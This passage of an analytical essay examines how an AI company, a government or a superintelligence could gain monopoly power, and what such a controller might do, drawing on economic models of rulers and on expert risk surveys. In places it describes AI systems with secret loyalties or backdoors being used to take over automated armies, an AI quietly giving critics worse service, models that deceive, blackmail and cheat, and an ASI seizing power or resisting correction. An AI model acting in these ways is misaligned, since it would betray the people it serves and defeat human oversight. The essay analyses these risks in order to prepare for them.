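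But Norway is not a full test of the intelligence curse, because oil provides only about 30% of its state revenue and the country still needs its people to work. Pensioners may be a better test, because they produce little, yet democracies spend heavily on them. According to figures Carvalho cites, poverty among older Americans fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, and higher public pensions account for the whole improvement. Votes can evidently protect people whom the economy no longer needs. But pensioners have working relatives, and human officials and judges enforce their claims, and no country's entire population has yet been in the same economic position.

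### Influence without a seizure of power

A dominant AI company could gain political power slowly and mostly within the law. Carvalho expects it to spend its profits on lobbying, political patronage and persuasion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a company with a temporary lead could file patents on an unprecedented scale, or shape national and international rules to make its lead permanent.

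The state could also come to depend on the company for revenue. Suppose that wages make up 60% of national income, roughly the American figure for the past century, and that the state taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. It would collect 26% of national income, more than two-thirds of it from wages. If wages fell to 10% of national income, the state would collect only 21%, and six-sevenths of that would come from profits. A company that earned half of all profits would pay 43% of the state's revenue.

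Raising the tax on profits from 20% to about 26% would replace the lost revenue, so the main problem is bargaining power. Carvalho expects AI companies to agree to pay more in exchange for a say in what the government finances. But a state that depends on a few taxpayers can still have power over them. Iraq and Saudi Arabia depended heavily on foreign oil companies, yet took over their operations between 1972 and 1980. Unlike an oil company, which cannot move its oil fields, an AI company can copy its model to another country if it has chips there.

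Control of an essential service would give the company another form of leverage. It could refuse to supply its critics, or give them a worse product without telling them. If a law firm's AI performed slightly worse whenever it worked on a case against the company, the firm would struggle to prove it. Carvalho thinks AI companies could even impose the equivalent of a national strike by withdrawing their systems from a country.

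Such a threat would work best abroad. The company's home government could send police to its data centres, but a foreign government might have nothing to seize. An open threat would also give every other customer a reason to look for a second supplier, so the company might get more from the fear of losing access than from cutting anyone off.

### A small group with an obedient workforce

A quicker route is a coup. Conspirators normally need the help of many officers and officials, any of whom might refuse or talk. If each person independently has a 2% chance of giving the plot away, the chance that it stays secret is 82% with ten people but only 13% with a hundred. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines how companies use AI internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. Without oversight,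 they could start using it to gain power for themselves, and they would need far fewer accomplices than conspirators normally do.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes AI systems with a secret loyalty to one actor. Such a system might appear to serve the law and the public while advancing the interests of a small group. A few compromised systems could be the source of an entire workforce, without the need to recruit human agents one by one.

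The conspirators would still need force, which an AI model alone can't supply, so this route becomes much more dangerous once governments have automated their armed forces. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways to take over an automated army, including political subversion, backdoors, hidden instructions from insiders and cyberattacks. If one company supplied the AI for the army, the police and the ministries, all their systems could share the same hidden loyalty.

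Drago and Laine are unsure whether automated armies would make coups easier overall. Fewer people would have to obey an order, but programmers could write software that limits who may give orders, whereas human armies rely on social norms. The outcome would depend on who could change that software and whether anyone else could inspect it.

Some developers acknowledge that the danger could come from their own industry. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten actions for every one of ours. He suggests that an existing power that built and controlled this country, such as a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor", might use it to dominate the world. Anthropic benefits when people believe that AI will be very powerful, but it benefits less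 obviously from the suggestion that an AI company might seize power. Amodei thinks people have good odds of overcoming the risks he describes if they act decisively.

### An ASI acting for itself

Amodei also thinks that if the imaginary country had aims of its own, it would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world. In his view, the best objection is that the AI would have no body. He replies that it could take control of existing robots or design new ones, and that people already carry out plenty of instructions from others they have never met.

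A dominant company would make this easier. If an ASI ran the business, it would already have access to bank accounts, suppliers and employees used to following its instructions. It would not have to break into anything, and the executives might believe they were still in charge.

Whether an ASI would want power is much less certain. Amodei says AI systems behave strangely for many reasons, and he worries that some of this behaviour could turn out to be persistent, coherent and destructive. He rejects the view that AI will simply do what its developers train it to do, because models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated. He also rejects the stronger claim that training must produce a hunger for power because power helps with almost any goal. That argument assumes a single-minded machine, whereas current models seem to have a range of humanlike motives and personalities.

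A fault like this would matter more in a monopoly, because every important institution might run on copies of the same model, and all of them could have the fault. If several developers supplied different models, some might lack the fault and could help people resist, although models trained in similar ways could fail in similar ways.

### Losing influence with nobody in charge

People could also lose political power without anyone taking it from them. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, companies let AI make decisions because their competitors do. Governments automate their armies and ministries because they fear falling behind other states. Politicians ask AI which laws to pass and how to word them. Elections continue, but citizens understand less and less of what the state does, and the state gradually needs them less.

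Breaking up a monopolist would not prevent gradual disempowerment, and could speed it up. Ten competing companies would be under more pressure to replace slow human managers than one company with no rivals, which could keep people involved if it wanted to. Competition therefore protects better against a controller than against gradual disempowerment.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) argues that such gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described. He objects that they include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out the conflict and collective resistance that have accompanied earlier technologies. People also respond to what they expect. A rumour that a sound bank is failing can cause a run that ruins it, and the expectation of powerful AI could similarly cause upheaval before the technology arrives. The local opposition that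 has already stopped some American data centres is a small example of the resistance he describes.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that resistance will be difficult because the pressures reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on changing policy and public opinion. Much also depends on timing, because a strike against automation is a serious threat only while employers still need the strikers. If Jedlička is right that people react to what they expect, they may act while they still have leverage. But his argument doesn't establish that they will win, or that the winners of a violent conflict will share power.

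### Would the state stop it?

The main reason to doubt that a company could seize political power is that only governments have armies. Data centres are large, have known locations and need a great deal of electricity, so a government can find them and cut off their power. It can also arrest the company's managers, break up the company or nationalise it. Carvalho's example of wartime factories is a precedent for such intervention, and the military uses of AI would give a government reason to intervene even in peacetime.

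An executive who openly defied a functioning state would probably lose, at least while human soldiers and police obeyed the state. A cautious company could avoid that confrontation by keeping its most capable model private, making itself useful to the government, and waiting until officials relied on its systems for defence and administration. A government that relied on the company to compete with China could legally break it up but would worry about losing the race.

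Breaking up an AI monopoly would be technically easier than breaking up a company in most other industries. A court could give every successor company a complete copy of the AI model, whereas in splitting an oil company it has to decide who gets each refinery. The court would still have to divide the chips and staff. The successors would start as equals, so customers would have a choice again, but there would also be more copies of a dangerous system to steal.

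Nationalisation prevents a corporate monopoly by creating a public one. The state would add the best AI to the army, police force and tax authority it already has, so it would not need to win customers, bribe legislators or plan a coup. This is one reason nonplus assigns most of the risk to routes that involve a head of government.

A nationalised ASI would not necessarily lead to tyranny. Voters in a democracy have a formal claim on what their government does, but not on what a private company does. A legislature and courts that could inspect the system and overrule its users might keep it in public service. But human officials currently provide much of the restraint inside a government, and rulers would be tempted to replace them with AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI administrators, if successfully controlled, would not build power bases of their own or challenge orders out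 of conviction. A president who took over the leading AI company in an emergency might therefore face less internal resistance than any predecessor.

State power is thus a strong obstacle to a firm's monopoly but a much weaker one to a government's. The protection nationalisation offers depends on whether anyone could still remove the people who direct the AI.

### Sabotage by rival states

Other countries might stop a government that its own citizens could not. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states will sabotage any attempt to dominate the world with AI. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now at Meta.

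Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state tries to build a superintelligence, it could be rational for a rival to sabotage the project. The rival would be at the state's mercy if the state controlled the system, and every country would be in danger if it lost control. Sabotage might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, no state would dare to try to build a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the major AI powers are already in roughly this position. They suggest making it more stable by communicating clearly how a conflict would escalate, letting rivals see into data centres, and building the data centres far from cities.

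They distinguish two kinds of superiority. A state with much better cyberweapons and drones could subdue many adversaries but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that fear, for instance if AI could locate every nuclear submarine and mobile launcher, or if a missile defence could stop any retaliation. Until then, a nuclear-armed rival could resist an economically dominant country, but most other countries could not.

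The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a state can wait until it is attacked before retaliating with nuclear weapons, but it has to carry out sabotage beforehand, based on what it believes about a rival's research. If progress accelerates, most of the leader's advantage may appear in the last few months, so a state threatening sabotage could attack a harmless project or wait too long. It might also destroy a data centre while copies of the model keep running elsewhere.

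The historical cases that Hendrycks and colleagues mention are not encouraging either. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, and both countries became nuclear powers. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An untraceable cyberattack would be less risky than an air raid, so states might be readier to sabotage AI than these cases suggest, but the damage would also be easier to repair.

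Sabotage is a more plausible defence against a conspicuous race for superintelligence than against a company that slowly gains influence over its own government. Foreign powers may not notice the company's growing influence, or may not mind it. Even if deterrence worked perfectly between the United States and China, each country could still end up under a single controller. The two controllers would limit each other's power abroad, but neither would have to give the people it ruled a say.

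## How a monopolist would treat everyone else

An unstoppable controller could rob everyone else, tax them, trade with them, support them or get rid of them. Kings and warlords have faced similar choices, and a few economists have applied theories about those rulers to superintelligence.

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans models an AI that wants only to make paperclips and starts with no power. It grows stronger by taking resources from the weakest people first, then works its way up until it is the most powerful agent. Gans argues that such an AI might hold back, because it would need other AIs to gather resources for it and might lose control of them. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) considers a harder case, in which a superintelligence is already overwhelmingly strong, gives no weight to human welfare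 and wants as many resources as it can get. Thompson argues that it would still usually have a reason not to take everything.

### Thompson's four games

Thompson describes four games between an ASI, which needs zinc, and humanity, which owns the zinc and acts as a single player. Humanity's position weakens with each game. Thompson writes the payoffs as letters, so the numbers here are only illustrations that follow his rankings.

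In the opening game, the ASI chooses whether to trade with people or steal from them, and if it steals, they choose whether to punish it. The ASI gains 5 from trade and 10 from unpunished theft, but loses 5 if it is punished. People gain 5 from trade and lose 8 from unpunished theft. If they would lose only 3 by recovering the stolen zinc and punishing the ASI, they will do it, and the ASI foresees this and trades. If they would lose 12, they will tolerate the theft, so the ASI steals. Thompson expects people to tolerate some minor harms from an ASI, just as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

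The next ASI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals, and people can move to a rival's territory. The game repeats forever. In each period the ASI can trade, steal everything or "skim", which means taking little enough that people stay. People lose 8 when it steals, 3 when it skims, and 4 in each period after they flee. Their best strategy is to stay if it skims and leave for good if it steals. Stealing earns the ASI 10 once and then 2 a period from what remains, while skimming earns it 6 every period and trading only 1. If δ is the value today of one unit of income next period, skimming is better when

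6/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 0.5. A patient ASI therefore skims. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which ASIs compete by taking less.

When there is only one ASI, or several that collude, people have no useful moves left. The ASI's calculation is still the same, because people will stop producing much zinc if it keeps taking it from them. A patient ASI therefore taxes them at a rate that leaves them a reason to work. Thompson expects an ASI to be very patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He also warns against a proposal to make AI systems safer by giving them only short-term goals. Such a system might have less reason to seek power, but if it had power anyway, it would have more reason to take everything at once.

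In the bleakest game, the ASI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no stake in people's future output. People move first. If they produce a surplus, the ASI steals it and earns 10. If they produce only enough to live on, robbing them earns it 1, ignoring them earns it 4, and paying in advance for zinc delivered later earns it 5, less a discount for the delay. It pays in advance if it values later delivery at least 80% as much as immediate delivery. Otherwise, it ignores them and they stay poor. Thompson adapts this game from Peter Leeson's research on bandits and traders in precolonial west central Africa.

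This last result depends on the ASI earning less by robbing an impoverished population than by trading, whereas in the previous two games it earns more by robbing. Under the earlier ranking, it would rob people even at subsistence. The threat to stop producing also fails if the ASI can force people to work. Thompson discusses enslavement as a variant of the monopoly game and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education whenever they raised output. By the same reasoning, the owner would also use any cruelty that raised output, as many slave owners did.

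Thompson concludes that full confiscation requires three conditions at once: people cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot leave, and the ASI is impatient. A superintelligence monopoly meets the first two by definition, so full confiscation is less unlikely than the three requirements make it seem. People would have to rely on the monopolist being patient and having a use for what they produce.

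### How much a patient ruler takes

Thompson's monopoly game builds on *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) by the economist Mancur Olson. Olson wondered why many Chinese people in the 1920s preferred the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed them heavily, to roving bandits such as White Wolf. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so his victims have no reason to produce more. A "stationary bandit" who controls a territory can collect more over time by taking only part of what people make and protecting them from other thieves. Olson calls the ruler's stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest.

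A simple example shows how far this interest protects people. Suppose a country's output is 100(1 − t) when the ruler takes a share t, so people produce 100 when he takes nothing and stop producing when he takes everything. His revenue is 100t(1 − t), which is highest when he takes half. If people can also leave, output falls faster as his share rises. If output becomes 100(1 − t)², for example, his revenue is highest when he takes one third.

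| | Best rate | Output | Ruler gets | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot leave | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| People can leave | 33% | 44.4 | 14.8 | 29.6 |

The ruler has the same motives in both cases. He takes less in the second only because people can go elsewhere, so the additional harm from monopoly comes from their loss of recourse, meaning any way to resist, remove or escape a ruler. Even under a perfectly rational monopolist, people lose 75 compared with having no ruler to pay, while he gains 25.

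An encompassing interest also gives the ruler a reason to pay for public goods such as roads and courts. *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* (Azfar and McGuire 2001) formalizes this. If the tax rate is t, the ruler keeps spending until one more dollar on public goods raises output by 1/t dollars, at which point his share of the gain just covers the cost. At a tax rate of 50%, he would build a road that cost 10 and raised output by 25, since he would collect 12.5. At a rate of one third he would collect only about 8.3, so he wouldn't build it. If people's ability to leave forces the ruler to lower his rate, they keep more of their income but may get fewer public goods.

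Azfar and McGuire also find that an autocrat can make a democratic government useless without banning it. In their model, a town under the autocrat elects its own government, which is free to tax and spend but chooses to do neither. The autocrat's tax is already so high that residents would lose more from the drop in output caused by a second tax than they would gain from new public services. A monopolist could thus leave local elections in place and still end up with local governments that do little.

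Thompson suggests that an ASI might commit to limits on what it takes, such as a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, so that people would dare to invest more. But Olson explains that an autocrat's promises are never fully credible, because no judge in his territory can overrule him. His subjects also know that he would gain from seizing their property if he started to take a short-term view, perhaps because his hold on power weakened or he had no heir. This problem is probably worse with a human controller, who will eventually die and may fear a coup, than with an ASI. But an ASI that expected a newer model to replace it could also take a short-term view.

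### When the land is worth more without the people

The example assumes that the ruler can profit from the country only through its people. But an ASI could give the land and energy that people use to machines, and it would gain by displacing the people if the machines yielded more than 25. Olson compares a stationary bandit to a rancher who protects his cattle and gives them water, but a rancher may also sell his herd if the land would earn more as a solar farm.

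A monopolist can gain from displacing people even when this greatly reduces a country's output. Machines that yielded 30 would produce much less than the 50 that people produce under his tax, but he would keep all 30 instead of a share of the 50. If people had enforceable rights to their land and paid no tax, they could produce 100 with it, so he would have to offer them at least 100 to buy it. He would then gain from displacing them only if machines yielded more than 100, and people who sold would be no worse off. Here too, the harm comes from the loss of rights that someone other than the monopolist would enforce.

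A patient ruler is more likely to replace people with machines. Suppose the machines cost 100 to install and yield 40 a year, which is 15 more than the ruler gets from taxing people. A ruler who expected to last five years would gain only 75 from the switch, less than the installation cost, so he would keep the people. One who expected to last fifty years would replace them. Thompson's ASI has a long horizon, which stops it from robbing people but also gives it a reason to invest in replacing them.

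None of Thompson's games includes displacement. In a footnote, he argues that an ASI would still value human output because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The ASI might mine zinc more efficiently than people do, but its time would be better spent designing nanomachines or doing interstellar engineering.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates comparative advantage and its limits with an example. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for the energy needed to make one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. But if the AI could take the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos.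 Comparative advantage shows that the AI does better by trading with people than by ignoring them, but not that it does better by trading than by taking the resources they live on.

Noah Smith has used comparative advantage to argue that people will still have work, but according to *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, he grants that full employment could break down if people and AI compete for a scarce resource such as energy. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that wages will stay above any particular level. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. *Wages under superintelligence* argues that if an ASI gets more out of every machine than people can, it will outbid them for machines, and they will earn only what they can make with their bare hands.

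Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives rough personal odds of one in three that this will happen within 20 years and two in three within 100, on the grounds that land and energy will eventually limit growth. Even if wages fell that far, people could still live well on other income, such as dividends or public payments. Under a monopolist, however, they would have that income only if the controller allowed it.

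Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own food to make guarding them worthwhile. By the same logic, if human labour became worth less than a person's upkeep, a monopolist's encompassing interest would not protect people.

Carvalho expects something like this under human elites. Once AI and robots can provide what elites want with less energy than people need, he writes, those elites might see "no reason for the masses to exist". Until then, they would value ordinary people only as customers with money left to spend. Both predictions follow from self-interest, but Thompson assumes that human work will remain worth having, so the ASI educates its subjects to get their output. Carvalho assumes that it may not, so his elites let people's skills decay. If superintelligence is as capable as its definition implies,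 Carvalho's assumption seems safer in the long run.

Thompson briefly considers an ASI that needs nothing from people but might harm them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that greater harm would give them more reason to find the money. But such an ASI may not want anything people can offer. Even if it did, nobody could stop it from taking the payment and polluting anyway.

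### Controllers who want more than revenue

Thompson's ASI and Olson's ruler don't care about other people's incomes, but a real controller might care somewhat. If it values each dollar that people keep at a fraction w of a dollar of its own, its best rate in the example without exit is (1 − 2w)/(2(1 − w)), for any w up to one half.

| Weight on other people's income | Best rate | Ruler gets | People keep | Machine yield at which displacement pays |
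|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 | 25 | above 25 |
| 1/5 | 37.5% | 23.4 | 39.1 | above 31.3 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 18.8 | 56.3 | above 37.5 |
| 1/2 | 0% | 0 | 100 | above 50 |

A little goodwill helps people a great deal because heavy taxes waste so much. A controller with a weight of one fifth gives up only 1.6 in revenue, and people keep 14.1 more. The same arithmetic applies to an ASI that values people, a possibility Thompson sets aside to study the hardest case.

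The formula also describes a ruling group that cares only about itself, if w is the group's share of market income. A group that earns a third of market income would choose a tax rate of 25%, because it pays part of its own tax. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that a majority with a large enough share takes nothing for itself. On this view, a monopoly that answered to half the population could treat the other half fairly well out of self-interest, but only while the half it answers to still earns a living in the market.

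The more a controller's machines produced, the smaller the share it would have to give up to support everyone else. If they produced 10,000 and that support cost 30, the share would be 0.3%. Carvalho doubts that elites would give even this much. A feudal lord knew his steward, butler and blacksmith, and had customary obligations to them. An owner with robot servants might never meet anyone poorer. That could weaken sympathy, although many rich people already give money to strangers on other continents. Even if Carvalho is too pessimistic, people who lived on such gifts would have no remedy if the giver lost interest or died.

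Vanity has less predictable effects. Olson writes that rulers' pursuit of military power, prestige and territory costs a country more than palaces or Imelda Marcos's three thousand pairs of shoes. A controller with expensive ambitions has a reason to collect as much revenue as possible, but it may keep people around if it wants admirers, since praise from machines might not satisfy it.

Fear and ideology can make a ruler treat people worse than Olson's revenue maximiser would. The economist Tyler Cowen objects in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) that Stalin and Mao may have wanted personal power, or something more idiosyncratic, instead of revenue. Mao held power until his death, but his long reign did not lead him to protect the people he taxed. The famine that followed his Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of them.

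Cowen adds that a stationary bandit has more to lose than a roving one, and may oppose reform because a richer and freer society could overthrow him. In the example without exit, raising the rate from 50% to 80% would cut the ruler's revenue from 25 to 16 and leave people with 4. If their poverty reduced his chance of losing power from 10% a year to 2%, he could expect to rule for fifty years instead of ten and collect 800 in total instead of 250. A monopolist who could not be overthrown would not need to keep people poor for this reason. The danger would be greatest while the monopolist was dominant but still afraid of being overthrown, so people could for a time be worse off with some recourse than with none.

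### The case for a benign singleton

A single controller might also do things that no group of rivals could. Bostrom argues that a good singleton could end arms races, stop a race to colonise space from using up resources that everyone might have shared, and steer the long-run evolution of intelligent life away from outcomes that nobody would choose. Competing ASIs might keep each other's takings low, as in Thompson's second game, and still fail to do any of this.

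Bostrom also argues that a singleton could contain many independent groups with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and need not be a rigid, meddling bureaucracy. A superintelligent machine could run one almost unnoticed, enforcing a few background rules such as a ban on violence. A good singleton might maintain a variety of societies so that they could learn from one another's mistakes.

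If such a singleton is possible, monopoly is not always harmful in itself. Some philosophers would disagree, because they think living at another's mercy is a loss of freedom even when the master is kind. But someone who cares only about how people fare should weigh the gains from coordination against the risk that the singleton goes wrong, which depends heavily on whether anyone could correct it.

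Suppose a good government has a 1% chance of turning bad each year. If people take twenty years on average to replace a bad government, they will live under one about a sixth of the time. If they can never replace it, the chance that they are living under a bad government is 63% after a century and 87% after two. The yearly risk of turning bad is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from people's ability to replace a bad government. An ASI whose values never changed might have a much lower failure rate, but its makers would have to get those values right at the start.

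A singleton has no outside rivals, so recourse would have to come from within it. Bostrom allows for this, since its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does. Olson's account of how democracy begins suggests that people could secure such an arrangement when no faction is strong enough to defeat all the others, because a faction sure of winning would have no reason to agree. After England's civil wars, no faction was that strong, so each accepted independent judges, a bill of rights and a parliament that included its rivals, as insurance against the rest.

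## How likely it is, and why an unlikely outcome can still deserve a plan

Researchers have asked hundreds of experts whether AI will concentrate power, but the outcomes they asked about are much milder than a superintelligence monopoly. The few estimates for the monopoly itself, including those from nonplus, rest largely on intuition. A government therefore has no reliable probability to use when deciding whether to prepare. Economists have long studied such decisions, notably on climate change, and their methods can justify spending money to prepare for an outcome that will probably never happen.

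### What experts have estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant recent evidence. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated the severity only of risks in fields they knew, and 80 of them claimed expertise in "power centralization". For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

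Power centralisation ranked fourth in mean severity, at 3.47 out of 5, just behind three risks tied at 3.49. On average, the experts saw an 18% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual, and an 11% chance if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to prevent it. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, 23.5% chose power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, came higher.

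The 18% refers to a broader risk than a superintelligence monopoly. The experts rated a concentration of power and resources in "certain entities or groups" that leads to unfair distribution and more inequality, and four rich AI companies would fit that description. The threshold for catastrophe was also fairly low. More than a million deaths or global authoritarian lock-in would meet it, but so would a financial loss of $100 billion, less than 0.1% of a year's world output. An expert could consistently think a catastrophe of this kind likely and a monopoly almost impossible. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

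Such estimates depend heavily on definitions. Forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Estimates that stop at 2030 also leave out the chance that a monopoly forms later.

The panel's figures may well be too high. Its members study AI risk for a living, and people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their colleagues do. Earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. This panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with mitigation. The 95% confidence interval around the 18% runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, but it measures only how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, not how wrong they might all be.

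Comparisons between risks may be more informative than the absolute numbers. With pragmatic mitigation, the experts' estimate for competitive dynamics (companies or states racing to deploy unsafe AI) fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%, while their estimate for power centralisation fell by about two-fifths. One expert explained that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical measures alone cannot easily reverse this. The difference is weak evidence that ordinary safety policy would reduce concentrated power less than reckless racing. The evidence is weak because Saeri and colleagues described the mitigation only briefly, so each expert may have imagined different policies.

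An older survey, from October 2023, covered monopoly more directly. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports how 118 AI researchers and 396 American voters rated 18 scenarios. One scenario was that within a decade or two, advanced AI would produce monopolies or concentrate power in a few companies with extreme influence over markets, the economy or the government. This wording also covers an oligopoly. Separate scenarios described an authoritarian country gaining a strategic advantage and an AI replacing existing governments. Across the whole list, voters rated the risks as both more likely and more harmful than the researchers did. The survey is now mainly of historical interest.

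### Multiplying the steps

An analyst can estimate the probability of each step toward a monopoly and multiply the results, rather than estimate the overall probability directly. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the method.

| Step | Probability if the earlier steps have happened | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| One company's lead in AI grows instead of shrinking | 0.5 | 50% |
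| Rivals fail to match its best system | 0.4 | 20% |
| Its control spreads to much of the economy | 0.3 | 6% |
| It gains political power before anyone stops it | 0.3 | 1.8% |
| It keeps that power and uses it at everyone else's expense | 0.5 | 0.9% |

The result is very sensitive to small disagreements. Raising every probability by 0.1 gives a product of 2.9%, and lowering every one by 0.1 gives 0.2%. Two people whose estimates differ by 0.2 on each step would therefore get answers that differ by a factor of fifteen.

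A more serious problem is that several steps may share a cause. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and fast progress makes most of the steps easier.

| Step | If progress is fast | If progress is slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead grows | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Rivals fail to match it | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Control spreads | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Political power follows | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
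| Abuse of that power | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All five | 7.9% | 0.005% | 3.9% |

The probability that all the steps happen is 3.9%. Multiplying the averages in the last column gives only 0.9%, less than a quarter of that, because it treats the steps as independent. They are linked: if the company's lead has grown, progress is probably fast, which raises the chance that rivals fail to catch up from 0.4 to 0.64.

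A shared cause can also lower the risk. A very large lead might frighten a government into acting early, in which case success at the first step would make the fourth step less likely.

The product also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that blocking an essential step makes one pathway safer, but that assessing the overall risk also requires looking for alternative pathways and shared weaknesses. For example, the five steps describe a company, but a government could reach the same outcome. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a government controls the leading AI, a 10% chance that it then uses the AI to escape elections and courts, and a 50% chance that it then abuses its power. If the two routes do not overlap, this adds one percentage point and roughly doubles the total.

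Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, build a second route into their formula for an AI catastrophe. They consider transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. If p₁ is the chance that it arrives, p₂ that it takes over decision-making, p₃ that its goals then conflict with human welfare, and p₄ that initially good goals later go wrong and the AI resists correction, the probability of catastrophe is

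p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If p₁ and p₂ are each 0.5 and p₃ and p₄ are each 0.2, the first route contributes 5% and the second 4%, so an analyst who counted only the first would miss almost half the risk.

Splitting a scenario into more steps can make it seem less likely than it is. Ten steps with an 80% chance each multiply to 11%, and people are reluctant to assign 99% even to a nearly certain step. Multiplying the chances of each step is therefore most useful for finding where two people disagree. They may agree that the risk is low but want different policies, because one thinks rivals will always catch up and the other thinks governments will always intervene.

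### What a small chance is worth

The simplest way to decide how much a risk matters is to multiply its probability by the harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a monopoly permanently lowers people's consumption by 30%. Most economists give less weight to losses in later years. With a constant 2% annual discount, all future years together count as much as 50 years of current consumption, so losing 30% of consumption permanently is equivalent to losing 15 years of it. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of 0.15 years of consumption.

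A policy that reduced the chance by a fifth, from 1% to 0.8%, would be worth a fifth of that, or 3% of one year's consumption. If the world consumes $80 trillion a year, that is $2.4 trillion as a single payment, or $48 billion a year forever at the same discount rate. The policy would be worth having if it cost less than that, even with a 99% chance that nobody would need it.

The policy's value varies greatly with the assumed probability and the weight placed on the future. The table shows this value as a share of one year's consumption.

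| Chance of the monopoly | All future years worth 25 | Worth 50 | Worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 3% | 6% |
| 5% | 7.5% | 15% | 30% |

In these figures, a 30% loss is exactly 30 times as bad as a 1% loss. Most people would find it worse than that, because they would give up luxuries before necessities. In a common formula, an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person who is twice as rich. A 30% loss then counts as 36%, and the policy in the middle of the table is worth 3.6% of a year's consumption instead of 3%.

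The least certain input is how much a policy would reduce the risk. Governments have never prevented a superintelligence monopoly, so they have no record to use in estimating the effect of a tax or an antitrust rule. If the policy in the example reduced the chance by a hundredth instead of a fifth, it would be worth only 0.15% of a year's consumption.

### Fat tails

Expected loss can depend mostly on outcomes that a typical forecast ignores. In the next table, harm grows tenfold from one row to the next. With a thin tail, the probability falls a hundredfold per row, so each row adds a tenth as much to the expected loss as the row above it. With a fat tail, the probability falls only fivefold, so each row adds twice as much as the row above it.

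| Harm | Probability, thin tail | Expected loss | Probability, fat tail | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.001% | 0.001 | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001% | 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.8 |

An analyst who ignored every outcome with a probability below 1% would miss four-fifths of the expected loss from a fat-tailed risk. If the pattern continued in further rows, the total expected loss would grow without limit.

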